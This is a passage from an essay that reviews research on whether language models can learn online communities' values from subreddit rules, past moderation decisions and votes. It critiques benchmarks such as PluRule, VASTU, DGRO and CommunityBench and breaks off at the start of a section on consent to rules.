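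A policy can consist entirely of cases. In *CaseLaw*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that models given a policy in a prompt can reach different verdicts on the same borderline post, and that small changes in wording can affect the result. Their system finds the 16 most similar posts in a library of 40,000 past cases. Each one that is similar enough to the new post counts as a vote for its own label, and if none is, a person decides. Moderators change the policy by relabelling cases. In the researchers' test, however, a policy change altered the labels of a fifth of the posts. If the same were true of the library, moderators would have to relabel 8,000 cases, which is much more work than editing a sentence.

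One objection to relying on cases is that any two are alike in countless ways, and somebody has to decide which similarities matter. Hart's example is a father who takes off his hat in church to show his son how to behave. The boy can't tell whether it matters which hand his father used. A case repository lets experts decide which similarities matter, and they may overlook what matters to other people. Similar cases can also mislead a model. In the Bluesky study, models did worse when shown the past decisions most similar to a new post than when shown typical examples of each violation, because they flagged too many posts.

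The more serious objection is that past decisions carry past bias. A model that learned from some subreddits' records would treat any mention of moderators as an offence, and nothing in the cases would reveal the mistake. Majumdar and colleagues list example decisions as a possible source of unfair treatment, but didn't test for it. Principles can help people recognise a bad precedent, though they don't guarantee good decisions either. Sunstein, for example, blames the US Supreme Court's 1927 decision to allow forced sterilisation on a sweeping appeal to public welfare that the judge hadn't checked against similar cases.

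*Alignment as Jurisprudence* therefore recommends using both principles and decided cases. The public would choose the principles, a language model would generate difficult cases for each one, and people would decide those cases. This answers much of the objection about bias, because the decisions would be made for this purpose instead of taken from the moderation record. A single community could also manage the work. A subreddit with ten rules, ten difficult cases per rule and three people deciding each case would need 300 decisions, which members as well as moderators could make.

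## Can language models apply a community's written rules?

Researchers began testing models on subreddit rules before chatbots were common. Park, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Community Sensitive Norm Violations in Online Conversations*, built NormVio, a dataset of about 20,000 removed comments, each with the rule a moderator had cited, and 32,000 comments that moderators had left up under the same posts. Models trained on it did better when they had the subreddit's name as well as the comment, and the best reached an F1 score of 79 per cent. Kumar, AbuHashem and Durumeric (2023), in *Watch Your Language*, gave GPT-3.5 the rules of 95 subreddits and asked whether it would remove particular comments. In the median subreddit, it matched the moderators 64 per cent of the time. Moderators had removed 83 per cent of the comments it flagged, but it flagged only 40 per cent of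 the comments they removed. He, May and Lerman (2024), in *CPL-NoViD*, put the subreddit's name, the rule and the conversation into one plain question, and trained a model that scored 78 per cent on NormVio. This task was easier than a moderator's, because the question already named the relevant rule.

Results varied widely between communities. Kumar and colleagues report that GPT-3.5's accuracy was 82 per cent on r/movies and 38.5 per cent on r/askscience, but the second figure is doubtful. They describe samples with equal numbers of removed and kept comments, and if so, their other r/askscience results imply an accuracy of about 55 per cent. Clearer evidence of poor performance on r/askscience is that GPT-3.5 flagged only 11 per cent of the comments that moderators had removed.

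### Choosing from the whole rulebook

In May 2026, Kachwala and colleagues released PluRule, a dataset with a task closer to a moderator's. The model reads a comment, the subreddit's description and all the subreddit's rules, then chooses the rule that the comment breaks or "No rules broken". The dataset contains 13,371 violations of 2,885 rules across 1,989 subreddits and nine languages.

To find the violations, the researchers searched about nine million comments by moderators for explanations such as "Your comment violates Rule 2". Software converted each moderator's comment and each rule into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then scored how similar the two were. The researchers accepted a match only if it scored above 0.79, where 1 is identical, and discarded the comment if more than one rule scored above 0.75. They then used a language model to check that the moderator was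 stating a violation and not just discussing the rule, which removed another 18 per cent of the cases. Three of the researchers labelled 100 moderators' comments by hand, and the software had picked the same rule for 96 of them.

The researchers paired each violating comment with a comment that no moderator acted on, taken from the same post. The right answer for this second comment is "No rules broken". They chose pairs that shared as much of the conversation as possible, so a model can't do well just by noticing that a thread is heated. A model that always answers "No rules broken" scores 50 per cent, which is the baseline.

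GPT-5.2, the best model tested, scored 57.7 per cent. It chose the right rule for 43 per cent of the comments that broke one and correctly cleared 72 per cent of the others. Context helped surprisingly little. GPT-5.2 scored 55.0 per cent with only the comment, the description and the rules. The earlier discussion added 1.2 points, the original post another 1.1, and labels showing who wrote each comment 0.4. Images made no difference, and more reasoning didn't clearly help. The smaller open models scored close to or below 50 per cent.

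On the evidence from Kachwala and colleagues, GPT-5.2 would be a poor moderator, but it clearly makes some use of a community's rules. It gave the right answer for 43 per cent of violations, while random guessing would do so for about 12 per cent, since the subreddits had 7.5 rules on average. Kachwala and colleagues describe the model as only slightly better than a trivial baseline, which is true of its accuracy, but that baseline never catches a violation. They also report that results get worse when each violating comment is counted twice. GPT-5.2's score does fall, to 52.6 per cent, but the baseline's falls further, to 33.3, so the model's lead grows from about 8 points to 19.

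Its accuracy also depended on the type of rule. It scored 69 per cent on civility rules and 63 per cent on self-promotion, but 47 per cent on rules requiring evidence, 44 per cent on relevance and 43 per cent on low-effort contributions. A model can often recognise an insult or advertisement without knowing anything about the community, but low effort is harder to judge. For example, the low-effort rule in r/santamonica prohibits treating the community as a "personal research assistant" without first searching its history. A model can't tell from a question whether the person who asked it searched first.

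### The general rule and the specific one

One of the researchers' examples comes from r/santamonica, where someone had posted a news story about a homeowners' association suing the city for approving a hotel redevelopment. One member called the project pointless, and another replied that hotels bring customers to local businesses and generate a lot of tax revenue. A third wrote back, "You must work for Dell", then accused Dell, evidently the hotel's owner, of avoiding taxes and called him a "right wing a-hole".

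GPT-5.2 could choose any one of the subreddit's seven rules or "No rules broken". It chose Rule 2, "Respect other redditors", on the grounds that the insult "definitely feels like a personal attack". The moderator had cited Rule 6, which bans calling people paid shills. The third member had no evidence that the person defending the hotel worked for Dell.

The model's explanation doesn't fit the rule it chose. Rule 2 is about respecting other users of the subreddit, and the insult was aimed at a businessman who wasn't in the conversation. The accusation was aimed at another user, but the model's explanation doesn't mention it. The model seems to have matched the rudest words in the comment to the most general rule about rudeness.

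For a moderator, this would be a minor mistake. The comment breaks a rule either way, and only the explanation to its author would be wrong. A reasonable moderator might have cited Rule 2, since accusing someone of being a shill is disrespectful. Moderators often have to choose between overlapping rules, and the choice depends partly on which rules the community has. Park and colleagues describe a comment on r/classicwow, a gaming subreddit, that told someone to "get over it you stupid idiot". The moderator cited the civility rule because r/classicwow had no separate rule against harassment.

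The mistake matters more for value specification. Rule 6 is one of the few rules that show what this community in particular cares about. It lets people take an unpopular side in a local dispute without others questioning their motives. If a developer used a model like this to compare a chatbot's draft answers, and the model treated Rule 6 as another rule about rudeness, the chatbot would only learn the politeness it already had. It could still suggest to a user that people who support the hotel have been paid to. The developer could reduce the risk by asking about one rule at a time, as He and colleagues did, so that a more general rule can't replace a specific one.

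### How much do past decisions help?

PluRule tests how well models apply written rules alone. Mazzoni and Failla (2026), in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, used the same data to measure the effect of adding past moderation decisions. They tested two systems, Jev and Laya, which read text but return a choice with a probability for each option instead of writing an answer. For each new comment, the researchers used software to find the five most similar comments from the same subreddit, then gave the system those comments and the moderators' decisions on them. Neither system was given the rest of the discussion.

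They began with the six subreddits that have the most data, including r/ChangeMyView, r/excel and r/pokemontrades. These six account for nearly half the pairs in PluRule. The table gives Jev's results.

| Information | Possible answers | Overall accuracy | Right rule chosen for violations | Compliant comments cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All rules | All rules, or none broken | 52.7% | 37.1% | 68.3% |
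| All rules and five precedents | All rules, or none broken | 65.1% | 62.3% | 67.8% |
| Five precedents only | Rules broken in those precedents, or none broken | 72.5% | 63.9% | 81.1% |
| Five precedents and the text of the rules broken in them | Rules broken in those precedents, or none broken | 71.1% | 66.0% | 76.1% |

Comparing the first two rows is the fair test of precedents, because Jev chose from the same answers in both. Precedents raised its accuracy by about 12 points.

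Jev scored higher without the written rules, as the third row shows, but it also had fewer answers to choose from. Suppose a subreddit has ten rules, and that three of the five precedents broke no rule while the other two broke Rule 2. With the full rulebook, Jev has 11 possible answers. With precedents only, it has two, "Rule 2" and "No rules broken", and a random guess would be right half the time if one of them is correct. If none of the five precedents broke a rule, "No rules broken" is the only possible answer. This happened for 9 per cent of comments in a smaller version of the test. The shorter list mainly helped Jev recognise comments that broke no rule. It labelled 81 per cent of them correctly instead of 68, but it was barely better at finding the right rule for a violation.

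With a shorter list, a model can also miss more violations. When Mazzoni and Failla ran the same comparison on PluRule's full test set, Jev's accuracy was 58 per cent with precedents only and 54 per cent with all the rules and precedents. But it found the right rule for 27 per cent of violations with precedents only, compared with 44 per cent when it also had all the rules. A community that relied on the shorter list would rarely enforce its less common rules, because they would seldom appear among five similar cases.

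The last two rows of the table can also be compared fairly, since the possible answers are the same. Adding the text of the rules to the precedents lowered accuracy slightly, from 72.5 to 71.1 per cent. This suggests that the full wording adds little once a system has a few similar decisions to follow. It doesn't show that Jev could do without rules altogether, because the precedents already included the names of the rules.

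Precedents mainly helped Jev name the right rule, which is where GPT-5.2 went wrong on r/santamonica. With the rules alone, Jev flagged 60 per cent of violating comments and named the right rule for about 61 per cent of those. With precedents as well, it flagged 74 per cent and named the right rule for about 84 per cent of those. Similar cases evidently show which of several overlapping rules the moderators tend to cite, something that is often impossible to work out from the rules alone.

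### When precedents help less

The gain was smaller on the full test set of about 2,800 pairs, where precedents raised Jev's accuracy from 48.4 to 53.6 per cent. A likely reason is that many communities had no precedents. Mazzoni and Failla took precedents only from PluRule's training data here, and 1,128 of the 1,989 subreddits have just one pair, which is in the test set. Those pairs make up about two-fifths of the test set. If precedents made no difference for them, the average gain on the rest would be close to 9 points. This is still below the 12 points in the six large subreddits, though some of the other communities had only one or two earlier decisions.

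Precedents made little difference to Laya's accuracy, which fell by 1.4 points in the six large subreddits and rose by 1.4 points on the full test set. But Laya was very weak to begin with. Given all the rules in the six subreddits, it chose the right one for less than 2 per cent of violations, compared with 29 per cent when it was given precedents and no rule text. These results are probably better evidence that Laya can't handle a long list of rules than that precedents are useless. They do show that a developer can't assume every system will use precedents well.

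Precedents helped Jev most with Facebook's hate speech policy, which has 41 categories. Given the whole policy, Jev was 29 per cent accurate without precedents and 52 per cent accurate with them. The researchers also replaced the category names with arbitrary codes, so that only the examples could show what each category meant. Jev did slightly better with the codes than with the names, so it may have been copying the labels of similar cases more than applying the policy. Copying might be good enough for a moderation tool, but it makes the improvement weak evidence that Jev could apply the policy to a new kind of post.

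Lu and colleagues also found that examples helped a lot, in a study of posts about conflict between men and women on the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu. A general-purpose model with the written policy sorted posts into four levels of risk with an average precision of about 50 per cent. The same model reached about 65 per cent when it had similar examples, and the researchers' own system, which decides by a vote among past cases, reached about 85 per cent. However, professional moderators had labelled that system's case library, and few subreddits could supply one as large.

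These findings seem to conflict with the Bluesky study by Majumdar and colleagues, in which examples were no better than the written policy, and the examples most similar to a new post made models flag too much. The researchers' choice of examples may explain this. For each type of violation, they gave the models the ten most similar posts that Bluesky had labelled, along with just ten safe posts, which came from the accounts of news media, governments and other organisations. Nearly every example that resembled the new post was therefore a violation. Mazzoni and Failla took the five most similar posts whatever the decision had been, so a model could also see similar acceptable posts. On a text version of the same Bluesky posts, with no written policy, this raised Jev's accuracy from 84 to 87 per cent. A developer who collects precedents should therefore save the comments that moderators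 approve as well as the ones they remove.

### Which rules are hard for every system?

Mazzoni and Failla also broke down Jev's results by type of rule. Jev's scores are slightly higher in this run than in the earlier ones because it had longer input.

| Type of rule | Test pairs | GPT-5.2 with full context | Jev with rules | Jev with rules and precedents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civility | 467 | 69% | 62% | 65% |
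| Self-promotion | 385 | 63% | 59% | 61% |
| Flair | 140 | 46% | 47% | 53% |
| Reposts | 83 | 44% | 43% | 45% |
| Karma | 31 | 44% | 32% | 37% |
| Location-based | 25 | 30% | 38% | 40% |
| Low effort | 21 | 43% | 38% | 38% |

Kachwala and colleagues conclude that models can enforce universal norms but can't adapt to local ones. The table is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because some of the samples are tiny. With 21 pairs, the margin of error on GPT-5.2's low-effort score is about 15 points either way, so the true score may be above 50 per cent. The researchers also checked whether models did better on types of rule that more communities share. The correlation was weak for every model and statistically significant for only one.

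But Jev and GPT-5.2 ranked the types of rule in nearly the same order of difficulty, even though they are very different systems and GPT-5.2 had much more context. This suggests that part of the difficulty comes from the task itself. To enforce a rule about reposts, someone has to know what others have already posted, and a rule about karma may depend on the author's account. A more capable model won't solve these cases without that information, though even a weaker one might do well if it could search the subreddit.

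### From test scores to real moderation

PluRule includes a violation only if a moderator publicly explained it. Kachwala and colleagues point out that moderators often remove serious offences without comment, so the dataset probably contains too many mild violations. Models might catch a larger share of the violations in a real moderation queue, where some comments are blatant abuse. The dataset also leaves out communities whose moderators rarely explain themselves, and nobody knows how well models would apply those communities' rules.

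The "compliant" labels are uncertain too. No moderator acted on these comments, but perhaps no moderator read them, as Park and colleagues say of similar comments in NormVio. If a model flags a violation that the moderators missed, the test counts it as an error. Some labels may also be out of date, because the researchers matched old decisions to the rules as they stood in November 2025. Moderators disagree with each other, which further limits how high a model can score, although that limit is probably far above what these systems reached.

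A bigger difference from real moderation is that half the comments in PluRule break a rule. Ye, Sikka and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Content Moderation*, followed 1.5 million English comments in 48 subreddits and found that moderators removed fewer than 2 per cent, or about 18 in every 1,000. At the rates it achieved on PluRule, GPT-5.2 would name the right rule for about eight of those 18 and wrongly flag about 274 of the other 982.

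The real number of false accusations would almost certainly be lower, because the compliant comments in PluRule are harder to recognize as compliant than ordinary comments. They come from the same discussions as the violations, and the researchers preferred comments with low votes when they had a choice. The Bluesky study better indicates how models perform on ordinary posts. Based on the scores that Majumdar and colleagues report, Google's Gemini 3.5 caught about 18 of the 27 violations in their random sample of 1,000 posts and wrongly flagged about 15 compliant posts. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 caught about 16 violations and wrongly flagged about 35 compliant posts.

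Both of those models are newer than GPT-5.2, which is now several releases old, so its 57.7 per cent on PluRule is not the limit for current models. But the Bluesky results don't show how much better newer models would do on subreddit rules. Bluesky's policy covers things like pornography, threats and rudeness, which most communities restrict in some way, and has nothing like the r/santamonica rule about shills. A newer model also isn't always a better moderator. Gemma 4, a much smaller model that anyone can download, had a higher F1 score than GPT-5.6 on the random posts (0.52 against 0.41).

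A community could also use an imperfect system only when its confidence is high. In the six large subreddits, Jev's confidence was at least 0.8 for 45 per cent of its decisions, and about 80 per cent of those were correct. On the full test set, 41 per cent of its decisions reached that level, but only 68 per cent of those were correct. These error rates are too high for automatic removals, but they might be acceptable for sorting a queue if moderators still make the decisions.

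Neumann and Turk (2026), in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, argue that better models won't remove every problem, because a prompt can never completely control what a model does. When *The Gray Area* tried 11 versions of its prompt on open models, the wording did matter less for larger ones. But Kumar and colleagues ran the same prompts and comments through two versions of GPT-3.5 released about three months apart. In the median subreddit, the share of removed comments that the model flagged fell from 63 to 40 per cent. A community that depends on a company's model should therefore keep a set of cases it has already decided and retest the model on them after every update.

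## Can a model learn a community's values from what its members approve?

Rulebooks and removals mostly show what a community won't accept. Votes and other signs of community approval are far more plentiful than rules, and votes rank acceptable comments against each other, which preference tuning needs. But people also upvote comments for reasons that have little to do with values.

### Training on votes

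In *COMPO*, Kumar, Park and colleagues (2024) gave a model the name of a subreddit along with each question, so that it could learn different answers for different communities. They used 187 subreddits in five themes. Subreddits within a theme discuss similar topics but have different standards. For example, r/AskHistorians expects detailed answers with sources, while r/History has no such rule.

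The researchers took pairs of comments from threads that began with a question. They treated one comment as the better answer if it had at least twice as many upvotes as the other. Early comments have longer to collect votes, so the researchers used a pair only if the more popular comment was posted later. This gave them almost 1.4 million training pairs.

They then tuned Llama 2 7B, a small open model, by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which does without a separate preference model. For a question x, a subreddit name r, a popular answer A and a less popular answer B, the training tries to reduce

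−log σ(β[log(p(A | x, r) / p₀(A | x, r)) − log(p(B | x, r) / p₀(B | x, r))])

Here p is the probability that the model writes a given answer, p₀ is the same probability before this stage of training, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The constant β controls how far the model can move from its starting point. The quantity falls when A gains probability relative to B. Because r is part of the input, the model can learn to favour A in one subreddit and B in another.

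GPT-4 then judged which of two answers would get more upvotes in a given subreddit. The researchers compared their model with one trained without subreddit names. As a control, they also compared their model's answers when given the right subreddit name with its answers when given a random one from the same theme.

| Theme | Subreddits | Wins against a model trained without names | Wins against the same model with a random name |
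|---|---|---|---|
| History | 5 | 62% | 56% |
| Politics | 63 | 60% | 59% |
| Finance | 11 | 57% | 52% |
| Science | 71 | 56% | 56% |
| Gender and sexuality | 37 | 55% | 54% |

The right name won on average in every theme, but often narrowly. In finance it barely beat a random name, so much of the advantage there may have had little to do with any one community's tastes. Another of the researchers' tests suggests the same thing. When they trained models to predict which of two comments had more votes, adding the subreddit's name raised accuracy by at most 1.2 percentage points, and it helped less when the question already made the subreddit easy to guess.

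Human judges preferred the answers from the model with names by 46.5 to 37.1 per cent, and called the rest ties. The difference was largest on r/Conservative (50.6 to 27.6 per cent), while the results for history were mixed. But most of the judges were not regular members, so like GPT-4, they were guessing what other people would upvote. Only 13 per cent were daily users of the subreddit they judged, and 42 per cent were new to it.

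### Small models as advisers

With the system from *Modular Pluralism*, a developer doesn't have to retrain the large model. The researchers trained six small models on left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning text from news and social media. Each small model comments on the user's question, and the large model can use the comments in three ways, including summarising them all (an Overton answer) or basing its answer on the comment that best fits a chosen group (a steerable answer).

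For a distributional answer, the large model answers once after each comment, and the system averages the probabilities, weighting each by its group's share of the population. Suppose two groups make up 60 and 40 per cent of a population, and the large model answers yes with probability 0.9 after the first group's comment and 0.2 after the second's. The combined probability of yes is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62.

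The researchers tested steering by asking the system for the most common survey answer among particular groups of Americans. With Llama 2 13B, its accuracy was 50.8 per cent, compared with 45.6 per cent for the best alternative method. With ChatGPT, the figures were 56.4 and 53.1 per cent. A developer can also add a missing community later. When the researchers added a small model trained on texts about African cultures, the system's answers moved about 7 per cent closer to survey results from Nigeria and Kenya, and its answers for other countries remained about as accurate as before.

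One weakness is that the final answers reflected only about half of the small models' comments. A more basic problem for learning values is that the small models learn from text without votes. A comment that everyone disliked counts as much in training as one that everyone loved, so the method is better at capturing how a group writes than what it approves of.

### Predicting what members will upvote

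*VASTU* (Goyal, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models can predict votes on Reddit, using 75,000 comments from 15 subreddits about gaming, science, politics, advice and general questions. In each subreddit, half the comments had scores in the top 5 per cent and the other half had scores below the 70th percentile. The models had to tell the two groups apart. All the comments date from May 2016 to February 2017, so the results describe what Reddit users liked a decade ago.

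The main measure is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen high-scoring comment above a randomly chosen low-scoring one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect model would get 1. A model with an AUROC of 0.74 puts about 74 of 100 such pairs in the right order.

| System | AUROC |
|---|---|
| ModernBERT, trained separately for each subreddit | 0.74 |
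| ModernBERT, trained once on all 15 | 0.73 |
| Gemma 3 4B, fine-tuned, given the subreddit's description and the comment above | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o, prompted with the same context | 0.62 |
| DialogRPT, an older model trained to predict Reddit scores | 0.59 |
| Ranking comments by how little toxic language they contain | 0.45 |

ModernBERT is an encoder, a kind of language model that classifies text instead of writing it. The last row, which is the most relevant to rulebooks, shows that ranking comments by the absence of toxicity did worse than chance, so a model that had learned only to be civil would be almost useless for predicting what members enjoy. Polite and supportive language was also an unreliable sign of approval. It was the strongest sign in advice subreddits, but it counted slightly against a comment in gaming, science and politics.

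The researchers conclude that communities need their own models. The table gives only weak support for this, because a single encoder trained on all 15 subreddits did almost as well as 15 separate ones. Either much of what earns votes is the same across Reddit, or the single encoder could identify which subreddit a comment came from.

They also report that language models given plain prompts missed over 80 per cent of the comments that members valued. In a sample of 150 errors, GPT-4o often rejected comments for being short or containing swear words, and it dismissed gaming in-jokes as irrelevant. The researchers suspect that safety training leads models to equate "desirable" with "sanitized".

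That is plausible, but the test probably caused some of the errors. The basic prompt asked whether a comment was in the top 5 per cent, although half the comments in the test were. A model that took the question literally would give far too few yes answers. GPT-4o's other scores also imply that it missed closer to 70 than 80 per cent of valued comments.

Comparing the models by AUROC is also somewhat unfair to the prompted models because they answered only yes or no, so two comments with the same answer count as a tie. An encoder gives finer scores, which can separate those comments. The encoders did so much better that they probably had a real advantage, but its size is uncertain, and the prompted models are now several generations old.

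### Learning from what a community leaves standing

Many communities have too few votes to learn from, or none. *Density-Guided Response Optimization* (Gerard and Volkova, 2026) therefore proposes a method (DGRO) that needs only replies that a community has accepted. Gerard and Volkova assume that accepted replies to similar posts tend to resemble each other, so a draft that resembles them is more likely to be acceptable.

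Suppose a developer wants to rank two draft replies to a post on r/ChangeMyView about banning cars from city centres. As with PluRule, software first converts posts and replies into lists of numbers. It then finds the past posts most similar to the new one (the researchers used 150) and collects the replies to them. Each draft gets a score for how closely those replies crowd around it, which is called its density:

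log p(x | h, c) ∝ log[(1/k) Σⱼ K(x, xⱼ)], where K(x, xⱼ) = e^(−‖x − xⱼ‖² / 2σ²)

Here x is the draft, h is the new post, c is the community, and x₁ to x_k are the accepted replies. K is close to 1 when a draft is near an accepted reply and falls towards 0 as the distance grows, at a rate set by σ. With σ = 1, a draft at distances of 0.5, 0.5 and 1 from three accepted replies has an average K of 0.79, while a draft at distances of 2, 2 and 3 has an average of 0.09. The first draft therefore becomes the preferred answer in a training pair, and DPO trains the model on that pair.

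Gerard and Volkova first checked the scores against votes. They took pairs of replies from seven subreddits and counted how often the reply with the higher density was also more popular. The table compares this method with measuring density among a random sample of the subreddit's replies, regardless of which post they answered, and with a model trained on labelled preferences.

| Subreddit | Density among all replies | Density among replies to similar posts | Model trained on preferences |
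|---|---|---|---|
| r/AskHistorians | 60% | 72% | 74% |
| r/AskHR | 68% | 71% | 75% |
| r/AskScienceFiction | 49% | 65% | 72% |
| r/AskSocialScience | 59% | 64% | 80% |
| r/ChangeMyView | 57% | 61% | 68% |
| r/AskBaking | 53% | 60% | 65% |
| r/AskCulinary | 51% | 57% | 72% |

Density among replies to similar posts did better than chance in every community tested, and in r/AskHistorians it almost matched the trained model. It generally worked best when one reply was much more popular than the other. It reached 95 per cent of its best accuracy with between 50 and 1,450 pairs of replies, an amount many small communities could supply.

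However, the pool of past replies in this test included the unpopular ones, so the scores measured how typical a reply was for that kind of post, not whether members had approved of similar replies. Typical replies evidently tend to be popular, but that tendency is a weak basis for training a model to participate in r/ChangeMyView. An argument that nobody there has made before might be the one that changes someone's mind, and DGRO would tend to give it a lower score.

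The researchers then used DGRO on eating disorder support communities on three platforms and on Russian-language groups that document a conflict. They had no labelled preferences for any of these communities. Three language models judged which answers were more relevant and authentic. They chose DGRO's answers over the untuned model's in 72 to 81 per cent of comparisons, and over those of a model with examples in its prompt in 60 to 66 per cent. DGRO had only a small advantage over a model trained simply to imitate the community's text, winning 54 to 58 per cent of comparisons. This comparison best isolates what the density scores add.

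The judges agreed with the majority of human experts on 78 per cent of a sample, so the results are reasonably reliable as measures of relevance and authenticity. But a reply can be relevant and authentic without being helpful, and an authentic reply could do harm in a community whose members encourage each other to eat less.

DGRO also has trouble when no draft is close to anything the community has accepted. In one case, someone had written about buying the weight-loss drug semaglutide from pharmacies that mix their own. DGRO ranked a definition of the keto diet above a draft that was confused but about the drug.

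Gerard and Volkova write that acceptance "should not be treated as normative endorsement or consent", because it reflects the people who take part and the moderators who decide what stays. Members who only read, and people who have left, have no effect on the scores. A coordinated group could also manipulate them. The researchers recommend human supervision for communities that are small, polarised or changing quickly.

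### A test across thousands of communities

These experiments cover at most a couple of hundred communities. *CommunityBench* (Lin and Wei, 2026) tested 17 models on 12,149 cases from 6,919 subreddits, with posts from December 2020 to September 2025. In most of the tasks, the model reads a community profile that GPT-4o wrote from popular posts and comments.

| Task | Best result | Model |
|---|---|---|
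| Choose the reply the community liked most, usually from about four | 40% correct | DeepSeek-V3 |
| Predict how approval was divided among the replies | 35% correct on the most popular reply | Grok-4 |
| Work out which community a set of replies and votes came from | 84% correct | GPT-4o |
| Write a reply that suits the community | Highest rating in paired comparisons | DeepSeek-R1 |

Guessing would be right about a quarter of the time on the first task, so 40 per cent is a modest result. The 84 per cent mostly reflects GPT-4o recognising the subject rather than the community's preferences. When Lin and Wei hid the votes, it still did 92 per cent as well as it had with them.

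Only the last task tests what models write. DeepSeek-R1 won it easily but was among the weaker models at choosing the reply that members liked, scoring 32 per cent. The two results are compatible because the judges were told to compare tone and style, and a model can evidently sound like a member without knowing what other members would approve of.

Models did better with a summary of the community than with its basic description, and better still with raw conversations. They did worse on small subreddits than on large ones. This is unfortunate for value specification, because developers most need evidence about the communities that models have learned least about.

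The answer key relies on estimated votes. Reddit publishes only a comment's net score, so Lin and Wei estimated its upvotes and downvotes using the share of upvotes on the whole post. Their formula does not account for when a comment appeared. They acknowledge that votes are a stand-in for preferences, and suggest adding moderation logs and information on whether comments follow the rules.

### What does a vote measure?

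Votes probably reflect more than what members value, because kind comments often score lower. Goyal and colleagues studied upvoted comments from 80 subreddits and tested how supportive, agreeable and polite language affected votes. Of the subreddits with a statistically clear result, about four in five were less likely to give such comments a high score.

I doubt this means most communities dislike kindness. A sympathetic reply may matter a lot to the person who asked for help and very little to anyone else, while a joke can amuse thousands of passing readers. Votes count how many people liked a comment, but not how much it mattered to them. A model trained on votes alone could therefore learn to entertain other readers instead of helping the person who asked.

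Luck and timing also affect votes. For *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, Glenski and Weninger (2016) ran a large experiment on Reddit in 2013 and 2014. Their software gave randomly chosen posts and comments one upvote, one downvote or nothing, and recorded the scores four days later. Not counting their own vote, one upvote raised a post's final score by 11 per cent on average. One downvote lowered a post's score by 5 per cent and a comment's by 37 per cent.

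The result for posts is convincing because the three groups were almost equal in size, as random assignment should make them. The three groups of comments contained 35,704, 31,830 and 28,952 comments, a difference too large to be chance. More comments must have dropped out of some groups than others, so the figure of 37 per cent may be wrong. Still, the finding for posts shows that a score partly records what earlier voters did.

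Early comments also have an advantage. In online peer-support groups for mental health, *Content Quality vs. Attention Allocation* (2024) found that the earliest comments received more upvotes despite being of lower quality. The researchers simulated voters who arrived at a steady rate and chose at random among the comments already posted. Real votes favoured early comments even more than the simulated votes did, so having more time to collect votes explains only part of the advantage.

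The method that Kumar and colleagues used, which keeps only pairs where the later comment scored higher, removes the most obvious part of this bias. But it also means that the first comment in a thread can never be the preferred answer, even if it is excellent and everyone likes it. The method also doesn't correct for the influence of early votes, since a late comment can get its first few upvotes by luck too.

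Net scores also hide disagreement. A comment with 60 upvotes and 40 downvotes has a score of 20, the same as one with 20 upvotes and no downvotes, so VASTU would treat the two alike. Group-aware consensus would distinguish them if the 40 objectors belonged to the same opinion group, but Reddit doesn't publish who voted for what. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that they had to assume each community has a single set of preferences.

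A system that relies on popular comments can make these effects stronger. In *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026) put 10,000 questions to Reddit Answers, the site's AI search tool, three times each. The tool strongly favoured comments that were already prominent. It was also more likely to use formal, directive comments than accounts of personal experience, and its answers used "I" much less than the comments they drew on. Someone who asked what it is like to live with an illness could therefore get advice instead of personal accounts.

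Votes are still of some use. In the study of 80 subreddits, GPT-4o judged that 135 of the 16,000 highly upvoted comments, less than 1 per cent, didn't deserve their votes. Most of the 135 were offensive or attacked someone. Members therefore rarely gave their highest scores to plain abuse, at least among comments that moderators had left up.

### What rules add to votes

The condition about moderators matters because votes and rules aren't independent evidence. Goyal and colleagues excluded removed comments from their study, so members' votes could show only which permitted comments they liked. In the 2022 sample, r/legaladvice was the only one of the 80 subreddits where humour didn't appear among the valued qualities. Personal stories didn't appear there either, and the subreddit's rules call personal anecdotes off-topic. Its members might like personal stories as much as anyone, but moderators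 remove them before many people can vote on them.

A developer who had only the votes wouldn't know why the stories were missing. Rules can supply the reason, or at least narrow it down. People may downvote a reply on r/ChangeMyView because it is rude, badly argued or takes a political position they dislike. If a moderator removes it under Rule 2, the developer knows that the problem was hostility. Many rules don't explain why they exist, but a developer can still learn more about the objection from a rule number alone than from a score of −12.

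Votes also rank comments without setting a fixed line between acceptable and unacceptable, so one comment comes first even if all of them are bad, much as DGRO had to rank one of two useless drafts above the other. A rule, by contrast, can exclude every option. This matters most for serious but rare harms. A comment that reveals where someone lives might get hundreds of upvotes before a moderator sees it, but the rule against doxxing applies however popular the comment is.

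Members with unpopular views have the most to gain from such limits. Suppose four-fifths of r/ChangeMyView's members oppose some policy and downvote anyone who defends it, however politely. A model trained on their votes would learn to avoid defending the policy, which would make it useless in a community that exists to challenge opinions. Rule 2 protects members on both sides from hostility, and Rule 3 protects them from accusations of bad faith. Some of moderators' aims are also hard to detect in votes on single comments. When Goyal and colleagues compared the qualities they had found with a list of moderators' aims, the aims missing from their findings included making members feel safe and supporting newcomers.

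Moderators can write rules to keep people out, so rules can also fail minorities. Far more people vote than moderate, and their votes can rank the answers that the rules allow.

A developer could therefore use the rules to decide which comments may appear as preferred answers, and then use votes to rank the ones that remain. On r/RoastMe, the rules would exclude any insult aimed at a child or at someone who hadn't given the sign of consent, and the votes would help the model learn which of the permitted insults people find funny. Gerard and Volkova suggest combining density with outside limits, and Kumar and colleagues suggest mixing learned preferences with controls that users can understand, but neither paper tests the combination.

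Such a test should include comments that members liked and moderators removed, because the two kinds of evidence conflict there. These comments are hard to study with ordinary data because a comment can collect few votes once a moderator has hidden it, so its final score may greatly understate how popular it would have been. A developer could instead show members a sample of removed comments and ask whether they like each one and, separately, whether they think the community should allow it.

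## Whose values do the rules express, and who may use them?

Moderators write a community's rules and decide which comments stay up long enough to collect votes, so other members could fairly object that nobody asked them. The usual defence of rulebooks rests on four premises:

1. Members chose to join.
2. Anyone who dislikes the rules can leave.
3. The rules are public, so people who stay know what they are accepting.
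4. The rules are the community's own, and no outsider imposed them.

If all four are true, a developer who trains a model on the rules is using values that the members have accepted. The legal scholar James Grimmelmann has made a similar case for community moderation in general. Koshy and colleagues summarise his case as saying that people can "agree to disagree" by sorting themselves into communities that match their preferences.

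### Joining and leaving

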